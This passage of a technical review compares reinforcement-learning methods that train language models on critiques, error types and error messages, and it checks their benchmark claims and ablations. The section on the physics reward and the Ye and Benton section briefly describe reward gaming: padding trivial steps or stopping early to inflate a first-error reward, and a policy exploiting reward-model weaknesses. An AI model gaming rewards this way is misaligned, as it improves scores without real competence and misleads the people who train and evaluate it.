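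GRPO then trains the generator on the retries, with a reward that depends only on whether each final answer is correct. STRIDE therefore keeps the pass/fail reward that it describes as a bottleneck, and uses the verifier's critique to change which answers the generator writes before they are scored.

Zhang and colleagues claim that this design guarantees "harmless policy improvement" even when the verifier is wrong. If a bad critique makes every retry fail, the generator learns nothing from those retries. However, a retry can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still earn a reward. The retries also train the generator on prompts that contain critiques, and the method has no safeguard against worse performance on ordinary prompts.

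The experiments give the claim some support. With a verifier that received no training, STRIDE scored 75.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, slightly above GRPO's 74.6%. When Zha and colleagues froze TANGO's verifier in a small test that involved joining the last letters of words, misleading step scores held back the generator, which finished below plain GRPO. The tasks and models were different, but the comparison suggests that keeping an unreliable verifier out of the reward is safer.

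### Results against TANGO

The Qwen experiment used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the generator and a general model of the same size as the verifier. The Llama experiment used Llama 3.1 8B for both. Reinforcement learning used only math problems, but the tests also covered logic, code, common sense and tables. The figures are average percentages of correct answers after 200 generator steps.

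| Generator and tests | GRPO | TANGO | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 37.0 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, other reasoning | 57.6 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.3 | 33.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama, other reasoning | 52.3 | 52.3 | 54.2 |

STRIDE did best in every row, but its leads in mathematics depend on very few questions. The average weights five tests equally, and three are small. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 questions each, and the AMC 2023 set has 40. With Qwen, STRIDE answered seven more of these 100 questions correctly than TANGO, which accounts for almost four fifths of its lead in the average. With Llama, three AIME questions account for about the same share.

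The paper gives standard deviations of around 2 points for these averages across three runs. The 2.5-point lead with Llama could easily be chance, while the 5.0-point lead with Qwen is less likely to be. For Qwen, Zhang and colleagues took the GRPO and TANGO scores from the TANGO paper, so small differences in set-up may also have contributed to the lead. A longer TANGO run, with 300 generator steps, averaged 49.5% in mathematics.

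STRIDE takes more computing time than GRPO because it trains a second model. To check whether the extra time explained the gain, the researchers gave GRPO the same 40 hours on eight processors.

| Qwen generator | Hours | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32 | 74.6% |
| GRPO, more steps | 40 | 74.4% |
| GRPO, larger batches of answers | 40 | 75.2% |
| TANGO | 40 | 81.4% |
| STRIDE | 40 | 84.6% |

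Extra time barely improved GRPO, so it can't explain STRIDE's lead. TANGO used as much time as STRIDE, and Zhang and colleagues report that the two verifiers improved at nearly the same rate. They conclude that the difference comes from giving the generator critiques instead of scores. But STRIDE, unlike TANGO, also restarts failed solutions from several earlier steps, which could help even without a critique.

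### Separating the restarts from the critiques

An ablation on MATH-500 separates the effects of the two changes. The last column shows how often a retry succeeded on problems the generator had failed.

| Training | MATH-500 | Successful retries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no restarts | 74.6% | – |
| Restart at the first error, no critique | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| Restart at the first error, with critique | 78.5% | 3.4% |
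| Restart at every step up to the error, no critiques | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Restart at every step up to the error, with critiques | 84.6% | 6.8% |
| The same, with step scores added to the reward | 82.6% | 5.2% |

STRIDE scored 10.0 points higher than GRPO. Restarts without critiques added 4.5 points, and critiques then added 5.5. The split depends on which is added first. If the critique at the first error is added before the earlier restarts, it contributes 3.7 points and they contribute 6.1. Averaged over both orders, critiques contributed 4.6 points, slightly less than half of the gain, while the earlier restarts contributed 5.2 and the restart at the first error 0.2.

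Even the versions without critiques use the verifier to locate the error and choose where to restart. This helped little when the generator restarted only at the first error, whereas in the code example knowing the location made an enormous difference. A guesser who knows that the second digit is wrong will try another digit, but a model that restarts at a difficult step without a critique may repeat its mistake. The verifier may also have picked the wrong step. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated its accuracy at locating errors at 0.08 early in training and 0.68 by the end. Restarting from earlier steps helps if the verifier marks an error later than it occurred.

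Step scores did well by themselves and were harmful only when combined with critiques. Adding them to the full STRIDE system lowered its score by 2.0 points, and the researchers suggest that inaccurate scores introduced noise. TANGO, which uses step scores but discards its critiques, scored 81.4% on the same test, higher than STRIDE with critiques at the first error only (78.5%) or with all its restarts but no critiques (79.1%). The comparison within STRIDE is cleaner than the one with TANGO, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

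The retries also show how the critiques help. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method can learn from problems on which GRPO gets no signal because every answer fails. If each retry had the same 6.8% chance of success, about 30% of groups of five would contain at least one correct answer and so produce a useful update. At 3.8%, the rate without critiques, the share would be about 18%. Both figures would be lower in practice because real problems differ in difficulty. Critiques therefore make successes less rare, so more groups produce a useful update under the pass/fail reward, but restarts alone already provide some of this benefit.

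Failing all five attempts in a group is weak evidence that such problems are "otherwise unsolvable", as the paper describes them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. Some retries might have succeeded if the generator had started the problem over from the beginning, but the ablation has no version that tests this. The closest is GRPO with larger batches, which improved only slightly.

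The ablation also does not test the parts of a critique separately. In the paper's worked examples, a single critique says which step is wrong, explains the mistake and supplies the correct expression. In the four-digit code example, this corresponds to the third row of the table, where the guesser learns the right digit. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues separated these levels of detail, a small model improved much more when told how to fix an error than when told what the error was. If STRIDE's generator responds similarly, much of the benefit of its critiques may come from the corrections. Comparing versions trained with only "this step is wrong", with "this step contains a sign error" and with the full critique would measure how much the error type adds.

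## Physics feedback chosen by error type

The critiques in STRIDE take the same form whatever the mistake. In the July preprint *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) choose the kind of feedback a model gets based on the type of error it made. They trained four small language models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, to solve school and college physics problems.

### Three labels and three kinds of feedback

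The verifier is GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. It compares the small model's solution with the correct one, finds the first wrong step, explains the mistake and labels it as a misunderstanding, a wrong concept or a miscalculation. The label determines the feedback. The problems and mistakes in the table come from the paper's appendix.

| Problem | Mistake | Label | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
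| A gas takes in 60 J of heat and does 30 J of work. By another route between the same states, it does 10 J of work. How much heat does it take in? (40 J) | Reads the 10 J as heat | Misunderstanding | An instruction to reread the problem |
| A diatomic gas does 10 J of work at constant pressure. How much heat does it absorb? (35 J) | Uses the heat capacity of a monatomic gas | Wrong concept | Formulas retrieved from a physics formula sheet |
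| How much heat warms 3 moles of helium by 20 degrees at constant volume? (748 J) | Loses a factor of 2 | Miscalculation | The output of Python code that redoes the calculation |

The small model then revises its solution, and training uses the revision. At test time, the model answers without feedback or any help from GPT-4o.

In *Improving Physics Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Mixture of Refinement Agents*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2024) had already used the same labels to correct answers without training a model. GPT-4o looked for errors without seeing the correct solution. On PhysicsQA, a set of 370 school problems the team collected, this method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 56.8% to 70.1%. GPT-4o scored 79.5% on the same problems, so some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o's better knowledge of physics.

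The 2024 results also suggest that some error types are easier to repair than others. On PhysicsQA, running code fixed about 73% of miscalculations, and rereading fixed about two thirds of the 14 misunderstandings. Retrieved formulas fixed slightly under half of the conceptual errors. (The paper's table swaps the last two labels, but the text and the number of errors fit this order.)

*Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) divides physics errors into much the same three types. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use four types in *PhysPRM*. They have no separate label for misreading a question, but they distinguish errors about physical mechanisms, states and processes.

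### A reward based on the first error

If the first error is at step e of a solution with n steps, the reward is:

r = e / (n + 1)

A nine-step solution that goes wrong at step 3 gets 3/10 = 0.3, and a correct solution gets 1. The score is 0.3 whether the error at step 3 is a misread quantity, the wrong law or an arithmetic slip. The model receives the error type only in the text it reads before revising.

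The 2024 system kept slightly more detail because it gave separate scores for concepts and calculations. A nine-step solution with a wrong formula at step 3 and an arithmetic slip at step 6 would have scored 0.33 for concepts and 0.67 for calculations. The new reward would be 0.3, regardless of the second error.

By contrast, *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) encodes the error type in the score. Calculation slips and other execution errors score between 6.0 and 7.9, reasoning errors such as a misapplied theorem between 3.0 and 5.9, and breakdowns such as an invented theorem below 3.0.

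Jaiswal and colleagues reward late errors more than early ones because an early error undermines everything that follows. However, a model could raise its reward without improving its physics. An error at step 3 of 9 earns a reward of 0.3. If the model added three trivial steps before the error, the error would be at step 6 of 12 and the reward would rise to 0.46. If it instead stopped at the wrong step, the error would be at step 3 of 3 and the reward would be 0.75.

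The researchers skip any first attempt with a reward above 0.9 because they consider it good enough. A ten-step solution that fails only at the last step gets 10/11, or 0.91, so the model receives no feedback on it even though its final answer is wrong.

A more serious problem may lie in the appendix code, which counts steps by searching for labels such as "Step 3:" and assumes one step if it finds none. The training solutions printed there have seven tagged parts and no such labels. If the models' answers had the same format, an answer with an error in the third part would earn 3/2 = 1.5, more than a correct answer would. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the solutions as numbered, so the real training data may not have this problem. They also acknowledge that unusual formatting would produce wrong rewards without anyone noticing.

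### How the reward changes the model

The reward for the revised solution sets the strength of each update. This reward is never negative, so training raises the probability of every revision it samples, including one that fails at step 3 of 9. Better revisions are raised more, so training still favours them over many samples. GRPO gives a clearer signal because it makes below-average answers less likely.

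The formula also subtracts the log-probability of the first attempt, which Jaiswal and colleagues present as a way to reward improvement. But they treat this quantity as a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction or size of the update. A revision that corrects a bad first attempt therefore gets no more credit than an equally good revision of a nearly correct one.

What the model learns by revising with feedback has to transfer to answering without it. The penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to answers written without feedback, so it partly hinders this transfer. The researchers did not record whether revisions were more accurate than first attempts, which would have shown how useful the feedback was during training.

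### Accuracy on five benchmarks

Jaiswal and colleagues compared their method with four others:

- Prompting asks the untrained model to reason step by step.
- Retrieval adds three passages from a formula sheet to the prompt.
- Supervised training teaches the model to imitate 2,494 worked solutions.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the supervised model further on pairs of a preferred and a rejected solution.

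The 945 test questions come from five sets: SciEval, PhysicsQA, the high-school and college physics parts of MMLU, and JEEBench, which uses questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The table gives the average accuracy over the five sets.

| Model | Prompting | Retrieval | Supervised | DPO | Feedback by error type | Lead over best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 5.2 |
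| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 41.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 53.9% | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 64.4% | 13.2 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.5% | 54.3% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 61.5% | 7.2 |

The new method had the highest average for every model, and retrieval had the second highest. With Qwen, though, retrieval beat the new method on both MMLU sets, scoring 59.4% against 55.0% on the high-school questions and 62.3% against 53.6% on the college ones.

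Jaiswal and colleagues claim in their abstract that gains across five benchmarks were 17 to 20% over prompting and 10 to 16% over the strongest baseline. The average gains were 11.0 to 21.4 points over prompting and 5.2 to 13.2 points over the strongest baseline. The abstract's figures match only the PhysicsQA results, where the gains were 17.7 to 19.9 points and 10.4 to 15.5 points.

Each result comes from a single training run. The limited number of questions alone gives each average a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 5.2-point lead with Qwen is much less secure than the two leads of about 13 points. Some scores also don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. For example, 49.62% on PhysicsQA would be 183.6 correct answers, so the scoring may have left out some answers or averaged several attempts.

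### Differences in training and help

Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the differences between the trained models to the training objective, since all started from the same base models. But the amount of training also differed. Supervised training made three passes through the data, and DPO then made one pass through its pairs. The new method began with ten passes of supervised training, followed by up to 60 passes of reinforcement learning.

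It also had GPT-4o to locate and explain errors with the correct solution in view, help that none of the alternatives received. (The paper is inconsistent about how far this help went. In the main text, GPT-4o produces all three kinds of feedback, while in the appendix Llama 3.2 3B handles the formulas and the code.)

The model first learns to imitate worked solutions in a supervised stage, so the researchers' claim that it never learns by copying correct solutions is true only of the reinforcement-learning stage that follows. The feedback also depends on the correct solution, which GPT-4o uses to find and explain the error.

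The model may also have benefited from familiarity with the questions. The training problems came partly from a book of 35 years of entrance-exam papers, and PhysicsQA uses preparation material for the same exam from 2000 to 2010. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the training and test problems as distinct and found no exact matches with JEEBench, but they did not formally check for reworded duplicates. Overlap can't easily explain the whole lead, because supervised training and DPO used the same problems and gained little or nothing over prompting. Many more passes over those problems could still have helped the model remember them.

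### Which errors remained

The next table shows how common each error type was among wrong answers on PhysicsQA, first with prompting and then with the new method.

| Model | Misunderstanding | Wrong concept | Miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.3% → 4.1% | 38.6% → 66.1% | 52.1% → 31.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.3% → 12.0% | 89.7% → 68.7% | 55.0% → 27.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% → 12.0% | 73.8% → 42.7% | 37.8% → 38.5% |
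| Phi 3.5 Mini | 8.1% → 6.4% | 50.8% → 56.7% | 56.9% → 23.5% |

Eight of the twelve shares fell and four rose. For each error type, the abstract quotes the fall in one model, using Phi for miscalculations and the smaller Llama model for the other two. It calls these the best observed cases, although conceptual errors fell further in Llama 3.2 3B.

One wrong answer can contain several types of error, so the shares for Llama 3.2 1B with prompting add up to 167%. The shares for Phi with the new method add up to 87%, so at least 13% of its wrong answers had no labelled error.

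These percentages are also shares of a shrinking number of wrong answers. Phi's conceptual errors rose from 50.8% to 56.7% of its wrong answers, but its accuracy also rose, from 33.4% to 53.2%. If these shares hold for all its wrong answers, conceptual errors fell from about 34% to 27% of all questions. Qwen's conceptual errors rose even by this measure, from about 27% to 33% of all questions. Llama 3.2 3B's miscalculations fell from about 27% to 21% of all questions, although their share of wrong answers barely changed.

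The paper is also unclear about who assigned the labels. According to the main text, four people with qualifying scores in the national engineering entrance exam assigned them, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The appendix, however, describes a language model assigning them.

### Conceptual errors after preference training

DPO had the most striking effect on error types. Conceptual errors appeared in 38.6% of Qwen's wrong answers on PhysicsQA with prompting and in 83.9% after DPO. For the other models, the share rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. These figures are not enough to show that pairwise rankings teach a model to write convincing solutions based on the wrong physics.

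The design of the pairs suggests a narrower explanation. Each rejected solution was a copy of the correct one with a single error injected partway through. The opening sections, which analyse the problem and name the physical principle, were identical in both. Jaiswal and colleagues designed the pairs this way to teach careful execution, so no solution was rejected for using the wrong principle. Other pairs could teach a model to tell right principles from wrong ones, just as the completeness pairs in Fine-Grained RLHF taught a reward model about missing information.

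However, the injected errors were not always limited to execution. In one printed example, the rejected solution uses the constant for a diatomic gas when the gas is monatomic. The appendix labels nearly the same mistake, made by a tested model, as conceptual.

The size of Qwen's increase is suspicious as well. The DPO model started from the supervised model, whose share of conceptual errors was 49.5%. With one pair per problem, DPO made only about 78 updates, and the number of correct answers on PhysicsQA rose from 87 to 90. Yet the share of conceptual errors rose by another 34 points. The total of the three error shares also rose, from 89% to 139%, so wrong answers received more labels on average. Some of the increase may reflect how the answers were labelled. The result is a reason to choose preference pairs carefully, but it is weak evidence against rankings in general.

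### Whether choosing feedback by type helped

Jaiswal and colleagues present one table as an ablation of the three kinds of feedback, but it only shows each baseline's error shares minus those of their method. They acknowledge that they never trained a model with one kind of feedback removed. Their evidence that the calculation feedback worked is that miscalculations became less common.

Miscalculations also made up a smaller share of wrong answers with retrieval and DPO, neither of which ran code to correct the models' arithmetic. In Phi's wrong answers, the share fell from 56.9% with prompting to 26.4% with retrieval and 27.8% with DPO, compared with 23.5% for the new method. In the smaller Llama model, the share fell from 55.0% to 30.0% with DPO and 27.5% with the new method. Most of the fall in these shares therefore needs an explanation other than code execution.

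The three kinds of feedback also differ in how much of the answer they provide. An instruction to reread the problem leaves the model to find the correction, while the code's output gives it the right number. If miscalculations are easier to fix in training, this may be because their feedback contains the answer. That kind of detail helped Don-Yehiya and colleagues' small model most.

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) includes a small comparison of error labels with advice, though it improves the instructions in a prompt rather than training a model. Descriptions of common error categories worked less well than advice with correct and incorrect examples. Shortening that advice caused the largest drop in performance, about 2 percentage points.

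Researchers could test the routing by keeping GPT-4o's explanations and either assigning the three kinds of feedback at random or giving the same full critique for every error. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from the explanations, the corrections or the extra training. A drop in accuracy would be direct evidence that the error type matters.

Routing can also do harm when the label is wrong. A model that misread a quantity gains little from having its arithmetic checked, and Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that badly aimed feedback may introduce new errors. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with database queries, where a model asked to correct a query that is already right often breaks it. They trained one model to predict error types before another attempts a repair, and found that the success of the repairs depended directly on how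 accurately the first model detected errors.

Small models are poor at such detection without training. On one set of physics solutions, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B had an F1 of 71.6 out of 100 for recognising correct steps but only 14.2 for wrong ones. PhysPRM, their version of the model trained on about 30,000 examples annotated mainly by Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 89.0 across their benchmark. A model of this size might therefore replace GPT-4o as the source of labels.

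PhysPRM writes a critique, a verdict and an error type for each step, because Dong and colleagues consider a scalar score too uninformative to diagnose errors in physics. Using it to choose the best of eight answers raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 8.9 points. To make that choice, however, they converted each verdict into a probability that the step was correct, averaged the probabilities and left out the error types. The error types and critiques matter more when a model revises its answer, where Dong and colleagues report gains of up to 10.3 points.

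## Error messages in place of pass/fail rewards

Jaiswal and colleagues needed GPT-4o to explain what was wrong with a physics solution. In programming, the computer often produces an explanation itself. If a program divides by zero, the system running it reports the kind of error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. Ordinary reinforcement learning discards this report and keeps only the 0 for a failed test.

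*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model on the error message itself.

### How a message becomes a score for each token

SDPO scores an answer token by token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
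2. A program runs each answer on some tests and records what happens. One message in the paper reads "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", followed by the line number, 73, and the last input.
3. The same model reads the problem again with the message added, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. It does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards those it gives with the message.

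The model with the message in its prompt is called the self-teacher, and the model without it is the student. The advantage of a token is:

advantage = log [P(token, given the problem, the feedback and the answer so far) / P(token, given the problem and the answer so far)]

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage. If one program in a group of four passes, each token in the three failed programs gets −0.25, including tokens in correct lines. With SDPO, a token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 once the error message is in the context gets log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, and a token whose probability stays at 0.95 gets 0. SDPO also calculates advantages for tokens that the model could have written instead, using the 100 most likely at each position. If the probability of one of these rises from 0.1 to 0.8, it gets +2.08, so the update favours a particular replacement. SDPO doesn't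 require a successful program, so the model can still learn when all four fail and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

The paper illustrates this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns "list(range(1, n + 1))", and the feedback is "Don't include n." A Python range stops just before its second number, so the "+ 1" puts n in the list. Given the feedback, the model's probabilities change around the "+ 1" and stay about the same almost everywhere else. GRPO would have penalised the function's name and the word "return" as heavily as the "+ 1".

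The feedback "Don't include n" gives a correction without naming a type of error. It contradicts the request, since most people would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n. SDPO would still train the model to leave n out, because the update contains no separate reward to counteract the feedback.

The teacher and the student share parameters, which can make training unstable. Hübotter and colleagues therefore let the teacher change only slowly, for example by using a running average of the student's past parameters. The best accuracy on programming problems in the first 90 steps was 49.3% with that average, 48.8% with a teacher that never changed, and 36.1% with an unrestricted teacher. Training with the unrestricted teacher then broke down.

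### Results on programming problems

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems released between February and May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The lead of 7.6 points amounts to about ten problems. Both methods trained the model on the same problems used to test it, with feedback from a random half of the tests that decided the final score. The result therefore measures how quickly a model learns to solve these problems, and is weaker evidence of how well it would program elsewhere. Hübotter and colleagues point out that SDPO outperformed Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but Claude did not have this training on the test problems.

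SDPO helped larger models more. It was slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and much better on the 8-billion-parameter one. It did worse than GRPO on an older model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. This is probably because a model given a message such as "division by zero" must still work out what it should have written, and a weak model may pick the wrong tokens. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on the 8-billion-parameter one.

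### How much the error messages contributed

The self-teacher is usually given more than error messages. If any answer in the group passed the tests, the standard prompt includes it as a correct solution. According to the paper's description, the prompt includes the error message only when no answer passed. The next table shows results on LiveCodeBench with different kinds of feedback. "Test output" means error messages and reports of failed tests.

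| Feedback | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful answer by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With test output alone, the student fell just short of the 41.2% that GRPO reached after 80 steps. Adding test output to successful answers raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points. It barely changed the teacher's initial accuracy, so it may help mainly on problems that no answer in the group has solved, where the teacher would otherwise have no extra information. Including the failed answer in the prompt did harm. The teacher tended to stay close to that answer and got the same test output 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the answer was left out.

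Another ablation averaged the token advantages into one number per answer. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO. Using a single number can therefore keep some of the benefit of richer feedback, if the number is calculated from that feedback. The rest of the gain came from giving different tokens different scores.

SDPO also outperformed GRPO on tasks without error messages. For science questions and for choosing the right software tool, the only feedback was pass or fail, so the teacher's input included a successful answer from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, based on the best accuracy within five hours of training.

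| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO beat SDPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo. Chemistry with Olmo accounts for about 70% of SDPO's total lead, and without it the average lead would be about one point. Any gain SDPO made on these tasks must come from the successful answers, from scoring individual tokens, or from both, since it cannot come from naming errors.

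The best evidence that the messages themselves help comes from nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of producing even one correct program in 64 attempts. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, and until its first success that copy had only test output to learn from. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for showing the model its earlier feedback in a long conversation. The sample is small, and the researchers kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved.

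Even here, the message combines an error type ("ZeroDivisionError"), a location ("line 73") and the failing input, which lets the model trace what went wrong. None of these ablations removes one part and keeps the others, so the value of the error type alone remains unknown.

### Training on revisions and critiques

For many tasks, no program can report an error, but another model can write a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has Qwen3-235B criticise the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which then revises them. At test time, Llama must answer without a critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns mostly improved the revisions and did little for first answers, so the paper proposes two methods that use the critiques to improve first answers too.

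The first method trains the model to give the revised answer directly in response to the original question. A revision's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the first attempts. Suppose four first attempts each score 0 and, after critiques, their revisions each score 1. If GRPO compared the revisions with each other, every advantage would be 0, but comparing them with the first attempts gives each an advantage of +1. The model therefore learns more when critiques improve its answers more.

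The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The added loss is:

loss = −log P(critique, given the question and the answer)

This is the most direct use of language feedback in this group of methods, because the model is trained to produce the critique itself. If the critique names a type of error, the model has to learn to name it too. Song and colleagues argue that this helps when success is rare, because a critique is available for every failure. With rewards, a model that succeeds with probability p needs on the order of 1/p attempts to get a reliable signal. Llama started with a success rate of 0.1% on one of their puzzles, which implies about a thousand attempts.

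The largest gains were in logic puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Llama's accuracy was 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO, 80.2% after learning from revisions, and 88.0% after learning to predict critiques. The differences were much smaller in mathematics. On MATH-500, after training on one of two problem sets, GRPO scored 52.6% and the other two methods scored 54.8% and 56.7%.

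Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a bare statement of whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well, so the chance to try again does not explain the gain. The content of the critiques mattered, but the experiment does not show whether the useful part was error types, error locations or whole corrections. The critic was about 30 times the size of the learner and could have supplied any of them.

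*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that puts all of a group's failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for improved versions. If no original answer succeeded and at least one improved version did, GOLF replaces one of the failures with a successful version. In a group of four failures, this changes the advantages from all zeros to +0.75 for the new answer and −0.25 for each of the other three. The reward remains pass/fail, as in STRIDE, and the critiques only help the model produce an answer that passes.

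GOLF matched the final scores of a GRPO baseline on three general chat benchmarks with about 2.2 times fewer training steps. On chat and writing tasks, removing the critiques lowered average performance by 18.9%, while removing the other failed answers lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, the failed answers mattered more: removing them lowered performance by 6.6%, compared with 4.9% for the critiques. A model can apparently learn from comparing several wrong solutions even without being told what is wrong with them.

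### Written assessments for subjective tasks

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks such as writing short stories, where only an expert can judge quality and the expert has little time. A stronger language model stands in for the expert and writes a detailed assessment of each answer along with a score. Ye and Benton fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce these assessments, then use it as the reward model for GRPO. When the policy starts to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, the reward model's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the answers falls. To correct this, they regularly collect fresh assessments and update the reward model.

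The policy in this system still receives a scalar reward, so the text improves only that reward. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments, did as well as it would have if the expert had scored every answer, but needed only a tenth as many expert assessments. Qwen3-8B, which wrote stories, needed a third as many to achieve the same result.

The most useful comparison here is with a grader that Ye and Benton gave only the expert's scores, for the same amount of data. With this grader as the reward model, the expert's scores of the policy's stories began to fall within 200 steps of every update. Another version used the written feedback without the expert's scores, and it worked as well as using both. The text clearly helped the grader, although the two graders also worked differently. The one trained on text wrote an assessment before scoring, as Critic-RM does, while the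 other produced a number directly.

### Why a better teacher may not produce a better student

SDPO assumes that a model is good to imitate once it has read the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) accepts this assumption and shows that SDPO training can still go wrong in two ways.

The first problem is that a small step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Agrawal and colleagues prove this with a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer. The table illustrates the effect with invented probabilities.

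| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style step | Student after moving a tenth of the way to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The teacher is better on average because it chooses the excellent answer half the time. But it almost never chooses the mediocre one, so that answer gets an advantage of log(0.01/0.60) = −4.1, far larger in magnitude than the other two (+1.6 and +0.5). The step removes a lot of probability from the mediocre answer, and most of it goes to the bad one. With a fixed teacher, the student in this example would eventually recover, since its average reward rises to 0.505 as it approaches the teacher. The proof shows that SDPO can make the student worse along the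 way, but not how often this happens with real feedback.

The second problem is that SDPO can miss early mistakes whose consequences appear later. Suppose a program's first line chooses an unsuitable method, but the error appears only in line 40. SDPO compares the teacher and the student at each token separately and treats everything before that token as given. If the error message changes the probabilities only at line 40, SDPO does not penalize the first line. In a two-step example from Agrawal and colleagues, this kind of training settles on an average reward of 1/3, while training that takes later steps into account reaches 2/5. The problem disappears if the teacher gives the first line a lower probability after reading the message, as a capable model sometimes would.

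Their alternative, DistIL, changes both parts. Its loss at each position is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities:

loss = −Σ P(token, teacher) × log P(token, student)

Under idealised conditions, a small step on this loss moves the student directly towards the teacher, as in the last column of the table, so a better teacher always improves the student. For each token, DistIL also adds a term that measures the average mismatch between teacher and student in the rest of the answer. Tokens that lead to a larger mismatch become less probable, so a mismatch at line 40 can also lower the probability of the program's first line.

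Three papers have now compared SDPO with GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, starting from Qwen3-8B.

| Comparison by | GRPO | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | 41.2% | 48.8% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 44.1% | 47.5% | 47.7% (GOLF) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% (DistIL) |

SDPO beat GRPO by 3.4 to 7.6 points each time, so its advantage on this test appears to be real, though the size depends on the set-up. The three methods that use feedback differ too little to be ranked. DistIL leads SDPO by about two problems, and GOLF leads SDPO by less than one.

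DistIL's lead was larger on the science questions, where it averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. In biology, SDPO beat GRPO with Qwen in this second set of runs, reversing the earlier result, but GRPO was still slightly ahead of both SDPO and DistIL with Olmo.

Evidence is mixed on whether accounting for delayed consequences helps. In a test on materials science, DistIL did worse without the term that does this. But Hübotter and colleagues had tried taking later tokens into account in SDPO and found no measurable gain.

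### Wrong and misleading feedback

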